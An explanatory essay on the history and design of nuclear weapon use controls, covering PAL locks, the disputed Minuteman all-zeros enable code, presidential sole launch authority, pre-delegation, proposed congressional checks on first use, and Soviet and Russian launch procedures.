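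Accounts of how the switch recognizes a code are mostly inference. Bellovin guesses that the devices up to Category D used something like a set of rotors that complete a circuit only when every rotor is in the right position. He found no evidence for a popular theory that the weapon stores its firing instructions in encrypted form and uses the code to decrypt them, though he thinks this would be a good way to build a lock today. For Category F, he cites a statement by Donald Cotter, a former senior Pentagon official for nuclear matters, that its circuits process information using cryptological techniques. Bellovin had also guessed that PALs cut the current to the detonators. Agnew's memorandum showed that this was wrong, and Bellovin accepted that interrupting the arming circuits made more sense, partly because a weapon that is armed but locked is still dangerous.

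Even with a perfect lock, control of a weapon depends on who holds the codes. Cotter wrote that giving the codes to too many people weakens control, but keeping them in too few places means an attack could destroy them all. He wrote that planners gave high priority to survival. Bellovin reports that PAL codes are fairly widely distributed, though not down to the people in charge of individual weapons, and that officials hold the codes that authorize use much more tightly. The code that opens a lock is separate from the message that authorizes an attack, so someone who obtained the code could use a weapon without that message.

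### Slow and uneven fitting

In March 1963 the government gave the PAL project its highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. Even so, the work lagged far behind the schedule Kennedy had approved.

Some locks were in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had none because the program had not reached them yet. Turkish forces controlled those missiles, while Americans held the warheads. To prevent a launch without his explicit permission, Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles if necessary. Wiesner's memorandum on the locks names the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy first, which contradicts Bellovin's suggestion, based on the missing locks, that the most urgent program must have covered Germany or France.

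In 1974 two members of NATO, presumably Greece and Turkey, came into armed conflict. The American defense secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs, more than a decade after a president had ordered the locks fitted, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of the weapons. Holifield had feared almost exactly this. It took another two years to finish fitting the locks.

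Stein and Feaver found that older mechanical locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1981, and that some remained in use until at least 1987. These locks discouraged casual tampering and delayed more determined attempts, but they could not stop a skilled group that had a few hours.

Bombers and land-based missiles inside the United States were a lower priority because no foreign troops stood near them. They mostly received coded switches on the aircraft or missile system, not PALs in the weapons. The Minuteman enable code is one of these controls. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer turned researcher, told Bellovin that they were in place by 1976 or 1977 and were added out of fear of insiders. A bomber can have both a coded switch and PALs. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs in their weapons before takeoff, because designers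 had left cockpit control of PALs out of the aircraft, apparently to save money. After that, the coded switch prevented the crew from using the weapons without a further code.

### The submarine exception

The Navy kept coded locks off its missile submarines until the 1990s, partly because the original reasons for the locks applied less at sea. No foreign forces have custody of a submarine's missiles, and there is little risk that anyone will capture them there. Sending a code to a submarine at depth is also slow. Bellovin cites a rate of about one bit a minute for the extremely low frequency radio that reaches submarines there. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so it would take about 40 minutes to send.

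That figure overstates the difficulty, because other radio links to submarines work at the speed of a slow teletype and could carry the code in seconds. The stronger argument against locks was that an attack might kill everyone who could send the code. Missile submarines exist to retaliate after such an attack and are the part of the arsenal most likely to survive it, but locks would have made them depend on the chain of command, which was the most vulnerable part.

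The Navy accepted some physical controls. For weapons on its ships other than submarine missiles, it long insisted on a removable component that the local commander kept until the decision to fire, as the National Security Archive (2022) recounts from Stevens's history of weapon safety at Sandia. Stevens called that method "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would have reduced readiness too much. For those missiles, the Navy relied on procedures that required several keys, announcements over the public address system and the cooperation of most of the crew.

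Those procedures were demanding, but they depended on nobody being able to get around the equipment. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member might have been able to launch one by tampering with metal shields around the launch circuits. Civilian and Pentagon officials judged the Navy's proposed fix inadequate, and the Navy then had to spend millions of dollars changing hardware and procedures across the fleet.

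The case against locks on submarines was always weaker for misuse by an insider than for capture, because an insider is already aboard. The Navy eventually added a control that works much like the coded switches on bombers and requires a code from outside the submarine. A 1997 submarine force newsletter that Bellovin cites still described the change as a plan, about twenty years after bombers and land-based missiles had received their locks.

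## Was the Minuteman unlock code really 00000000?

Long before 1977, every Minuteman launch center had a panel with dials for entering a code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the dials had to read eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The Air Force denies that eight zeros ever served as the code. The surviving documents suggest that the dials were set to zero, although the zeros may not have been a code in the strict sense. They also show that before 1977 the crews needed no code from outside.

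### The claim and the denial

Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974. According to the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*, he was responsible for ten Minuteman II missiles and was a backup for 40 more. He later co-founded Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons.

Blair (2004) told the full story in the essay *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*. He had asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on the Minuteman force. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential. Blair then told him that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had set them all to zeros because it worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

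The story did not spread widely until December 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. In January 2014, Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* reported the Pentagon's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. The Pentagon also described enabling and launching as separate processes. According to Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), the Pentagon's reply also said that the launch centers did not store the codes.

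In a March 2015 rebuttal, Blair (2015) stated his claim more exactly. He wrote that before 1977, the panel had to be set to eight zeros when the crew turned their keys. The crew knew the number, he wrote, and the missiles would not accept a launch command without it.

### The manuals

Blair relied partly on two Minuteman technical manuals. The first, in a version that took effect in June 1973, describes an enable panel with eight thumbwheels, which crews were to keep at 00000000 "under normal conditions". During a launch, an officer turned a switch on the panel 45 degrees, and the panel supplied a code to a second panel, which sent the command that readied the missiles. Turning the switch was step 5 of the launch checklist, which had no step for entering a code and did not mention an unlock code.

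The phrase "under normal conditions" leaves open the possibility that crews were supposed to dial in a different code in wartime. Blair answered that he and thousands of other former crew members could attest that the wheels stayed at zero throughout the firing procedure. The checklist supports him, because it would include a step for changing the wheels if there were one, and it doesn't. A *Launch Checklist* for the Titan II, a larger missile, does include a step for entering a code word, with instructions for what to do if the equipment doesn't accept it.

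By March 1978 the Minuteman thumbwheels normally stood at P7P7P7P7P7P7, and a new step, 16A, had a crew member insert an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair found no earlier mention of unlock codes in the series, which goes back to 1962. But the order numbers suggest that the 1973 manual covers the Minuteman II and the 1978 manual the Minuteman III, so the comparison alone doesn't quite prove that the procedure changed in between. SAC's official history for 1977, now declassified, confirms that it did.

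### Rivet Save

The history links the new panel to a program called Rivet Save. According to Blair, SAC had wanted for years to save money by employing fewer missile officers. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* puts the cut at a third of crew members.

Under the old schedule, a crew went out to the missile field for 36 or 40 hours. The officers worked underground in blocks of eight or twelve hours and rested in quarters on the surface while another crew took over. The National Park Service dates the change to a single 24-hour shift at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota to July 1977. With no second crew on site, the officers on duty had to sleep underground in turns. In *Behind Blast Doors* (Wilderman 2020), a retired missile officer recalls that at one of Ellsworth's launch centers, the deputy slept from seven in the evening until three in the morning,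 and the commander from three until nine.

This weakened the two-person rule, because for much of the night only one officer was awake in the room with the launch equipment. The keys were still too far apart for one person to turn both, but SAC wanted another barrier against a launch while one officer slept. It first removed the enable code from the launch center, to end what its historians called the center's "independent launch capability". Then it installed a remodeled panel that could ready the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code from headquarters in the launch order.

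A coded lock thus compensated for a relaxed two-person rule. Blair added that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules, and that the Air Force had tolerated it. If he was right, Rivet Save permitted what crews were already doing and added a safeguard that the force had needed even before the rule changed.

Blair's 2004 essay implies that his own efforts prompted the change. He had pressed the Air Force about the locks after leaving it, and in 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article about terrorists seizing control of missiles. He then writes, "The locks were activated in 1977." Bellovin also thought the article had prompted a quick official reaction. But Nuclear Companion places Rivet Save in the mid-1970s, and SAC could hardly have designed and installed new panels within months of an article. Blair's earlier letters may have helped. By 2015, Blair himself attributed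 the change to the need to let crews sleep.

### Could both sides be right?

The 1973 manual suggests that the code in the Air Force's denial was not on the thumbwheels. When an officer turned the enable switch, the panel made a "secure code" available for transmission. The crew had not dialed in a secret number, so the equipment presumably stored one.

Later documents suggest the same thing. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) refers to an "operationally coded enable panel" and separately restricts visitors who know the unlock values. Space War describes a routine code change in which officers replace the launch center's codes, and the consoles there have both launch and enable panels. Nuclear Companion describes the modern arrangement most clearly. To ready the missiles, the crew needs a secure code held in the panel and an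 unlock code that arrives with the order.

Perhaps the old panel worked the same way but without the second code. The zeros would then have been a resting position for dials that nobody used, like the row of P7s on the new panel before an order arrived. In that case the stored code may never have been eight zeros. The Air Force's sentence would be literally true, and Blair would also be right that the panel had to read 00000000.

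Blair's accounts of the zeros differ. In 2004 he called them the "secret unlock code". But in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book about nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that before 1977 crews needed no unlock codes to launch. The later account fits the manual better.

It is unclear what would have happened if someone had set the wheels to another number. If that would have kept the missiles from becoming ready, the zeros worked as a combination, whatever the engineers called them. Blair remembered a checklist item for crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialed in another digit. That suggests a wrong setting could cause trouble, but it might also have been a routine check of the panel.

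The Air Force's one sentence about zeros is easier to defend than its reply as a whole. The committee had asked about 1962 to 1977. According to Blair, the Air Force described the later procedure, in which a code comes from outside, as the practice of the 1970s, and illustrated it with a picture of the newer panel. The reply did not mention that SAC had changed the equipment and the procedure in 1977.

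### What the crews already had

For anyone worried about a rogue crew, the digits matter less than whether the officers could launch without receiving anything from outside. Before 1977 they almost certainly could, because the enable code was kept in the launch centers until the command removed it that year, according to SAC's history.

Before that date, two officers who agreed to launch therefore had both keys and could ready the missiles by turning a switch. This was against the rules, but the officers didn't need a code from anyone else. Other crews in the squadron could still cancel the launch command. But Blair confirmed in 2014 that a lone crew's vote launches the squadron's missiles once the one-vote timer runs out, if no other surviving crew vetoes it. On one version of the system, the 1996 rules set that timer to at least six hours.

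The stored code probably had some value, because someone who tapped into the cables between a launch center and a silo would presumably have needed it to send a valid command. It was useless against people inside the launch center, whether crew or attackers who had forced their way in. An engineer could truthfully have told McNamara that Minuteman had a coded enabling system, and McNamara could have taken this to mean that the crews did not have the code. His account is a recollection from some forty years later, but such a misunderstanding is plausible.

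SAC also turned off the PALs in bombs on alert aircraft, but a coded switch in the cockpit replaced them. Minuteman crews had no such second lock until Rivet Save, which Blair called the first technical obstacle to an unauthorized launch of their missiles.

### Errors in the popular version

Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013) says SAC set the code to zeros on "all 50" missiles almost as soon as McNamara left office. Blair gave no date for the decision. Minuteman entered service in 1962, so his claim covers 15 years at most. The force grew to 1,000 missiles, and a single squadron had 50.

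A more important mistake is to place the lock inside the warhead. Blair encouraged it in 2004 by calling the locks "permissive action links" (PALs). A few months later, in *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) was not particularly surprised by the zeros, but Blair's term puzzled him. He objected that the Minuteman device was not a PAL, because it controlled only the missile. A thief who detached the warhead would have left the device behind. The distinction also weakens the charge that SAC defied Kennedy's order of June 1962, which covered weapons assigned to NATO and not missiles in American silos.

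The Air Force reportedly denied the story, though some retellings also claim that the service admitted it. Blair's support came from the documents and from outside experts. Commonplace Facts quotes one of them, the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who judged Blair correct on the main historical point, that the Air Force, and SAC in particular, generally resisted technical safeguards that might make the weapons harder to use.

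Accounts of the newer system contain errors too. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers* reported that crews had to dial in a 16-digit code that only the president or his successors had. Blair later told the National Park Service that the military holds both the unlock codes and the launch authorization codes, and that the president has a different set. If so, Rivet Save took the unlock code away from the crews but left it with the military command above them.

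### What would settle the rest

An engineering description of the old enable panel would answer most of the remaining questions. It should show whether the thumbwheels affected the enable command, and therefore whether any number other than eight zeros would have kept the missiles locked. The full text around the "normal conditions" line in the 1973 manual might explain when crews were supposed to use a different setting. Historians would need SAC's code-control records from the period to learn whether the stored code itself was ever all zeros. The Air Force could probably release those records without much risk, since it replaced the codes decades ago.

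Older papers may show whether McNamara's Pentagon asked for a lock that would stop the crews themselves or only one that would stop outsiders from sending commands to the silos. A redacted report of the Fletcher Committee, posted in 2016, lists technical documents from August 1961 on protecting Minuteman against unauthorized and inadvertent launch. The library of The President and the Bomb includes an item from August 1963 titled "Permissive Link for Minuteman".

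## Who can check the person who gives the order?

Rivet Save put a new restraint on the missile crews, but nothing similar restrains the president, who has sole authority to give a nuclear order. At least two people must act together to authenticate, transmit and carry out that order.

### One person decides

Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that officers in the Pentagon's war room add the authentication and unlock codes to the president's order and send it directly to the commanders of the submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. The defense secretary has no step in this sequence. In Blair's account, the designers built the system to enable a quick strike, not to block one.

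In the early Cold War, officials worried more about generals than about presidents. Blair explained in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that they feared the military might use nuclear weapons without adequate civilian authority, so they assumed that the leader at the top would be sane. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* still counts keeping launch authority out of military hands as a virtue of the procedure. Congress rarely questioned the assumption. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) hearing where Feaver testified, the chairman said that neither chamber's foreign affairs committee had met on the subject since 1976.

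Some officials have tried to improvise a check. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) repeats second-hand accounts that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's state of mind, told military leaders not to carry out nuclear orders without consulting him first. In January 2021, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, with similar worries about President Trump. Milley later told Congress, in a memorandum summarized by the Congressional Research Service, that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. He would help authenticate an order and make sure the president was fully informed, but he had no veto.

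Schlesinger's instruction, if he gave it, would have worked only if officers had obeyed him over the president. The duty to refuse an unlawful order, a separate check, also depends on an officer's courage. In April 2026 a former CIA analyst claimed that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. According to International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026), nobody has corroborated the story and the White House called it false.

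### From warning to launch

The main practical argument for leaving the decision to one person is lack of time, and time is shortest in a launch under attack. The Joint Chiefs defined this as launching after the detection of an enemy attack but before the first warhead arrives. The steps, with published estimates, are as follows:

1. Sensors detect the attack. In the early 1960s, radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Satellites deployed in the early 1970s could detect missiles soon after launch.
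2. Officers assess the warning and hold the emergency call, which by some estimates leaves the president less than 10 minutes to decide.
3. The order goes out and the crews launch. A RAND report of 1975 estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision.

A missile from Russia takes 30 minutes to arrive. If the American missiles need seven minutes to launch after the order, the president has to decide within about 23 minutes of the enemy launch, and detection, assessment and the call use up part of that time. A missile from a submarine near the coast takes 15 minutes, which leaves only eight for everything before the order. The seven-minute figure is half a century old, so these are only rough estimates.

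Officials have long disagreed about whether anyone should plan to act this fast. In 1961 McNamara assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, gather the leaders, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. But according to one witness, he said furiously that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary. The National Security Archive (2019), which published the documents, quotes a later critique from the Carter administration, according to which a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

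The option to launch the Minuteman missiles before attacking warheads landed entered the American war plan in the late 1970s. Harold Brown, who later became Carter's defense secretary, had argued in 1970 that it would make an attack on the missile fields unattractive, because the missiles might already be gone. In the fall of 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, urged the administration to cancel the option. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the missile fields were under attack. He also pointed out that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy other American missiles arriving later. That November the North American air defense command had a false warning of a Soviet attack.

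Brown's argument requires only that an enemy believe the United States might launch, and President Reagan's policy made use of this. His directive ruled out relying irrevocably on launch on warning but called for keeping Soviet planners strongly uncertain about the American response. But keeping the option open to deter an enemy also leaves it available to a president who receives a false warning. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama both criticized the high alert that makes a prompt launch possible, but neither ended it as president.

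A second person could take part in a decision this fast only if already on the call. The defense secretary would be on it and could say yes or no in seconds, but would rely on the same warning as the president.

### Permission in advance

An enemy might also kill the president or cut communications before any order went out. Eisenhower dealt with this through pre-delegation. An authorization of May 1957 allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances if there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to make a specific decision. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked his defense secretary, Thomas Gates, to make sure all the commanders understood them the same way.

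Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held this kind of authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. During the Cuban missile crisis, NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. General Curtis LeMay, who headed the Strategic Air Command, read the limits more loosely than Eisenhower might have wished. He told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

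A plan called Project Furtherance provided, in certain circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968, advisers recommended that President Johnson allow a response against only one of them, and that he keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. Their advice implies that the president's existing instructions might have authorized a commander to destroy one country for what the other had done.

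The case for pre-delegation is largely that the alternatives are weak. The legal line of succession runs from the vice president through two leaders of Congress to the cabinet. An attack might kill many of them, and few of the survivors would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Command could instead pass automatically from the defense secretary down through the ranks, but Feaver and Geers doubt that this would be constitutional. It might also produce several acting presidents at once as communications failed and came back. Pre-delegation leaves legal authority with the president, who can make the terms as narrow as he likes and take back command once his orders can get through. It also costs almost nothing, while nobody could afford communications that would survive every possible attack.

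But delegating launch authority in advance requires writing instructions for a war that nobody can foresee. Strict conditions may not fit what happens, while loose ones leave a general to decide whether to start a nuclear exchange. Officers under attack may want to use their weapons before losing them, whereas a political leader might accept the losses to keep the war from growing. Publishing the terms would help deter an enemy but might also show the enemy how to get around them. Authority should return to the president once communications are restored, but this would be hard to arrange in a fast-moving crisis.

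Feaver and Geers think the case is stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-armed air defense missiles. These are useful only for a very short time. Most would have exploded over the United States and Canada, so using them would put less pressure on an enemy to escalate. Eisenhower still worried about the allies whose territory was at risk.

In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these permissions. Whether any remain is not public, though war planners were still debating the idea in the 1980s.

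### Why a lock and pre-delegation conflict

Pre-delegation gives a commander permission to launch when nobody in authority can be reached. If his weapons need an unlock code that only Washington holds, that permission is useless once Washington is destroyed, so he must have the code beforehand. The crews below him will act only on a message that passes their checks, so he also needs the means to produce one.

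A commander who is given the unlock code and the means to send a valid order in case the president is killed also has them while the president is alive. A crew that receives a correct message can't tell whether the conditions for sending it have been met. Feaver and Geers write that such a commander must be able to make an unauthorized use look authorized to everyone further down the chain. The lock still stops a thief or a rogue crew, but only the commander's own integrity stops him from misusing the weapons.

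### Proposals for a second political key

People on both sides of the debate over sole authority agree that a president whose country was under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress. But if the United States were considering using nuclear weapons first, during a conventional war or against a country that had not attacked it, the president might have hours or days. Most proposals to limit sole authority therefore apply only to first use.

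Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, would require the defense secretary to certify that a launch order came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Either could delegate the task. Betts and Waxman want to restrain a president who acts without thinking, but they also worry that officers might refuse a genuine order because it seemed irrational. Officers would know that a certified order was real and lawful. The procedure would also make it harder for a deranged aide or a hacker to insert a false order.

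Neither official's certification would cover whether the strike was wise. An attorney general who thought it lawful but disastrous would have no formal grounds to withhold consent, but could argue against the strike when asked to consent.

*The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, which Representative Scott Peters introduced in the U.S. Congress, keeps the words "valid and legal" but drops the attorney general. No more than seven days before the strike, the defense secretary would have to certify both points to five congressional leaders, who would have no vote. Senator Edward Markey's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* goes much further and requires a declaration of war that expressly authorizes a nuclear first strike. Senator William Fulbright tried as early as 1972 to ban nuclear use without a declaration of war, according to Whitlark (2019), who urges caution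 about legislating any such check.

In the Los Angeles Times essay *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked on national security in the Clinton administration, say they would accept a law that only required the president to consult congressional leaders before first use of nuclear weapons. They would also welcome a law that required authorization. Under a consultation law, the president could listen to every objection and still go ahead, so consultation is not a key in the strict sense.

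| Proposal | What must happen before first use | When the requirement does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman, 2017 | Defense secretary certifies the order as valid; attorney general certifies it as legal | Under enemy attack |
| Peters bill, May 2025 | Defense secretary certifies to congressional leaders that the decision is valid and legal | Declared war; response to a nuclear attack; launch on warning |
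| Markey bill, January 2025 | Congress declares war and expressly authorizes the strike | After the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs confirm a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies |
| Andreasen and Lake, June 2026 | President consults congressional leaders, or obtains authorization | For example, declared war; a truly imminent nuclear attack |

### Where first use ends

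How much these proposals would change depends on their exceptions. Markey's bill has no explicit exception for incoming missiles that have not yet landed. If "nuclear strike" means a detonation, the president could not launch under attack without authorization from Congress. Critics of prompt launch would welcome this, but it would remove an option that successive administrations have kept for deterrence.

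Peters's bill makes a broad exception for launch on warning. It applies when warning systems have detected a missile that would land on the territory of the United States or a listed ally, and the text does not require the missile to be nuclear. Read literally, the bill would suspend the certification requirement if one conventional missile were fired at South Korea. It also doesn't limit the American strike to the country that fired the missile. A court or a careful lawyer might read the exception more narrowly, but neither is likely to be consulted in the minutes available for a decision.

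The hardest case is a preemptive strike, ordered because intelligence suggests that an enemy is about to launch. American war plans have included such strikes since 1960. A preemptive strike is first use, but it may be as urgent as a response. The two bills make no exception for it. Andreasen and Lake make one if the enemy's attack is "truly imminent", but somebody has to judge whether it is. If the president decides that alone, the exception restores much of the power that the rule was supposed to limit.

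### The objections

The constitutional objection is that Congress cannot interfere with the president's powers as commander in chief. The reply in Markey's bill is that only Congress can declare war and that a nuclear first strike is a major act of war. The *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025*, from Rep. Scott Peters's office, argues more modestly that the Constitution does not define the commander in chief's powers, which leaves Congress room to act. Betts and Waxman say their procedure helps ensure that the president's commands are properly carried out. That argument works well for the defense secretary's certification, which tests whether an order is genuine, but less well for the attorney general's, which could stop a genuine order.

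The dispute is not settled, and presidents claim considerable freedom to use force. During the 2026 war with Iran, the White House argued that the commander in chief could order limited military operations to protect the country, according to the Reuters article *US Senate to vote on resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers*. That argument would be harder to make for a nuclear first strike, which few people would call limited.

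American and NATO strategy has always kept open the possibility of using nuclear weapons first. Defenders of first use also fear that requiring other people's consent would weaken deterrence, because an enemy might doubt the threat. Two private certifications should do little damage, since the officials could act within hours and the option of first use would remain. A vote in Congress could do more, because a public debate on whether to authorize a nuclear strike would warn the target, which might disperse its forces or attack first.

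Betts and Waxman answer the complaint about delay by exempting responses to enemy attacks. Their answer is convincing for a strike planned over several days, but it does not cover a preemptive strike, where even an hour's delay might be too long. Supporters of a second key could reasonably reply that mistaken intelligence would also do the most harm in a preemptive strike.

Blair raised a different problem with relying on a declaration of war. A conflict might last for years, and a president could decide on an ill-conceived nuclear strike long after Congress had voted. The 2025 Markey bill partly addresses this by requiring Congress to expressly authorize the nuclear strike. Peters's bill does not address it, because it drops the certification requirement in any declared war.

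The more serious weakness of a key held by the cabinet is that the president chooses the cabinet. Andreasen and Lake doubt that an officer's refusal would stop a president willing to dismiss anyone in the way, and the same doubt applies to a defense secretary or attorney general. Dismissing them would at least take time and alert other people. Congressional leaders are more independent because the president can't remove them, but they are harder to reach and to brief in secret.

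### No change by late 2026

Neither the executive branch nor Congress has adopted a second key. PolicySoup's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* still listed the Peters bill in committee in September 2026. PolicySoup's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* listed Markey's Senate bill in committee in June, and Congress Docket's page on the House version showed no action since the day it was introduced. Any of these bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. An earlier, weaker bill, *H.R. 8902* (2022), would only have required the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

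The war with Iran made the question more urgent. In April 2026 Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". In October he said he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump rules out use of nuclear weapons against Iran*. More than 200 civil society groups still asked Congress to act, citing his frequent changes of policy, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*.

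Congress has had little success restraining even the conventional war. In June it passed a resolution to end the fighting, but the resolution had no legal force and Trump ignored it. The Senate rejected another in November by 48 votes to 51, as Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. Democrats will take the Senate majority in January, but a president could veto a binding limit on first use, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

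The Peters and Markey bills would be binding because they would forbid spending money on a first strike that did not meet their conditions. But they would not add any device to the launch system. If a president ignored the law, the order would still reach the crews with the right codes, and the officers handling it would have to know that the conditions had not been met. Betts and Waxman expect a law to help then by giving officers a clear legal basis for refusing.

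## How do other nuclear states divide control?

The Soviet Union reportedly built a restraint on first strikes into its launch system, whereas the Peters and Markey bills would impose one only by law. The Soviet command network would not carry a launch order until a person or a machine had signaled an enemy attack, so a leader who wanted to strike first needed other people to enter a false signal. Other states use simpler measures. China and India have kept warheads away from missiles, Pakistani officials say they use coded locks, and Britain trusts its submarine crews. All five governments publish much less about these arrangements than the United States does, so outsiders often depend on a retired officer's memoir or an official's unverified claim.

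### Keeping warheads away from missiles

Soviet control of nuclear weapons began with physical separation. Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, recounts in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that the first Soviet weapons were stored as components that only specialized crews could assemble. For about a decade those crews belonged to the weapons industry. In 1958 the job passed to a new branch of the Defense Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, which still handles Russia's nuclear weapons. Early missiles stood on duty without warheads. If an order came, the directorate's troops would have taken warheads from storage to the missiles and mounted them. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons aboard.

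When warheads are stored apart from missiles, neither a rogue missile crew nor a rogue storage unit has a complete weapon. Troops also need time to fetch a warhead and mount it, and a false alarm will usually come to light before they finish. Separate storage therefore gives some protection against a launch that is properly authorized but mistaken, which a coded lock does not. But an enemy can disarm the whole force by destroying a few depots or the roads out of them.

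The Soviet Union gave up separate custody of warheads for its main missiles in the second half of the 1960s because it wanted missiles in silos to be ready at short notice. Specialists installed the warhead and handed the armed missile to its crew. Ships' crews already took custody of naval weapons when they sailed. When crews received an order, they checked its codes against those distributed in advance by the General Staff, the military's central planning and command body. Blocking devices like American PALs came much later.

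### How Russia authorizes a launch

Once armed missiles were in the field, Soviet designers needed another way to prevent an unauthorized launch. One participant later told Podvig that they wanted such a launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though no outsider can check whether they succeeded.

Their main safeguard was to leave the launch network disconnected. In peacetime it physically can't carry a launch order. The country's leaders first have to issue a "preliminary command", which connects the General Staff to the missiles but does not launch them.

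Podvig's account of the procedure draws heavily on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet missile forces. After a validated alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff's command center sets up a secure conference call, which probably has to include the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send the preliminary command from their briefcases, known as Cheget. The General Staff then waits for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Only then would the leaders decide whether to order a launch, and they might not order one if the attack was a single missile that looked like an accident.

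In Russia, the leader's order to launch goes to the General Staff's central command post, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. Officers there issue the launch order with one code that proves it is genuine and others that release the weapons. The president therefore cannot fire missiles directly from a briefcase, as is popularly imagined, because the General Staff controls the codes needed to carry out a launch that political leaders permit. Since December 2014, a new national defense center in Moscow has housed the section that manages nuclear forces, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*.

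The number of leaders who must agree is uncertain. The 2001 chapter describes a supreme commander who decides on the advice of the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig now considers it almost certain that the Soviet leader did not have sole authority, but says there is no reliable information about exactly who must be on the call. The evidence about today's Russian president is even weaker.

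The chapter is more definite about a first strike, concluding that the supreme commander cannot decide on one alone. The system releases a launch order only after a "missile attack" signal, which normally requires satellites to detect launches and radars to confirm them. If Russia struck first, there would be nothing to detect, so staff at the central command post would have to generate the signal by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defense minister. The leader chooses the defense minister, however, so the Soviet safeguard shares a weakness with the American proposals for a second political key.

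Dividing control among a few senior officials also offers little protection when those officials conspire, as happened in the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters cut off Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday residence in Crimea, which left his nuclear briefcase useless. The defense minister, who had his own briefcase, was one of the plotters.

### Would Russia wait for explosions?

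A false warning can't by itself cause a launch if the leaders wait for nuclear explosions. The 2001 chapter described launch on warning as a main Soviet option. Podvig has since concluded that Soviet planners considered it in the late 1960s and rejected it. The Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders several minutes to decide, and satellites added little time. American missiles of the 1970s were also too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, so the leaders could wait and still strike back. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved toward launching while an attack was still under way, but only after the first explosions.

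Soviet planners accepted heavy losses under this approach. According to one document that Podvig cites, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers were assumed to survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Russia may have become less willing to wait before using nuclear weapons. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows their use if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain. He infers that the procedure has not changed, since the reasons for it have not, but a change would be hard for outsiders to see.

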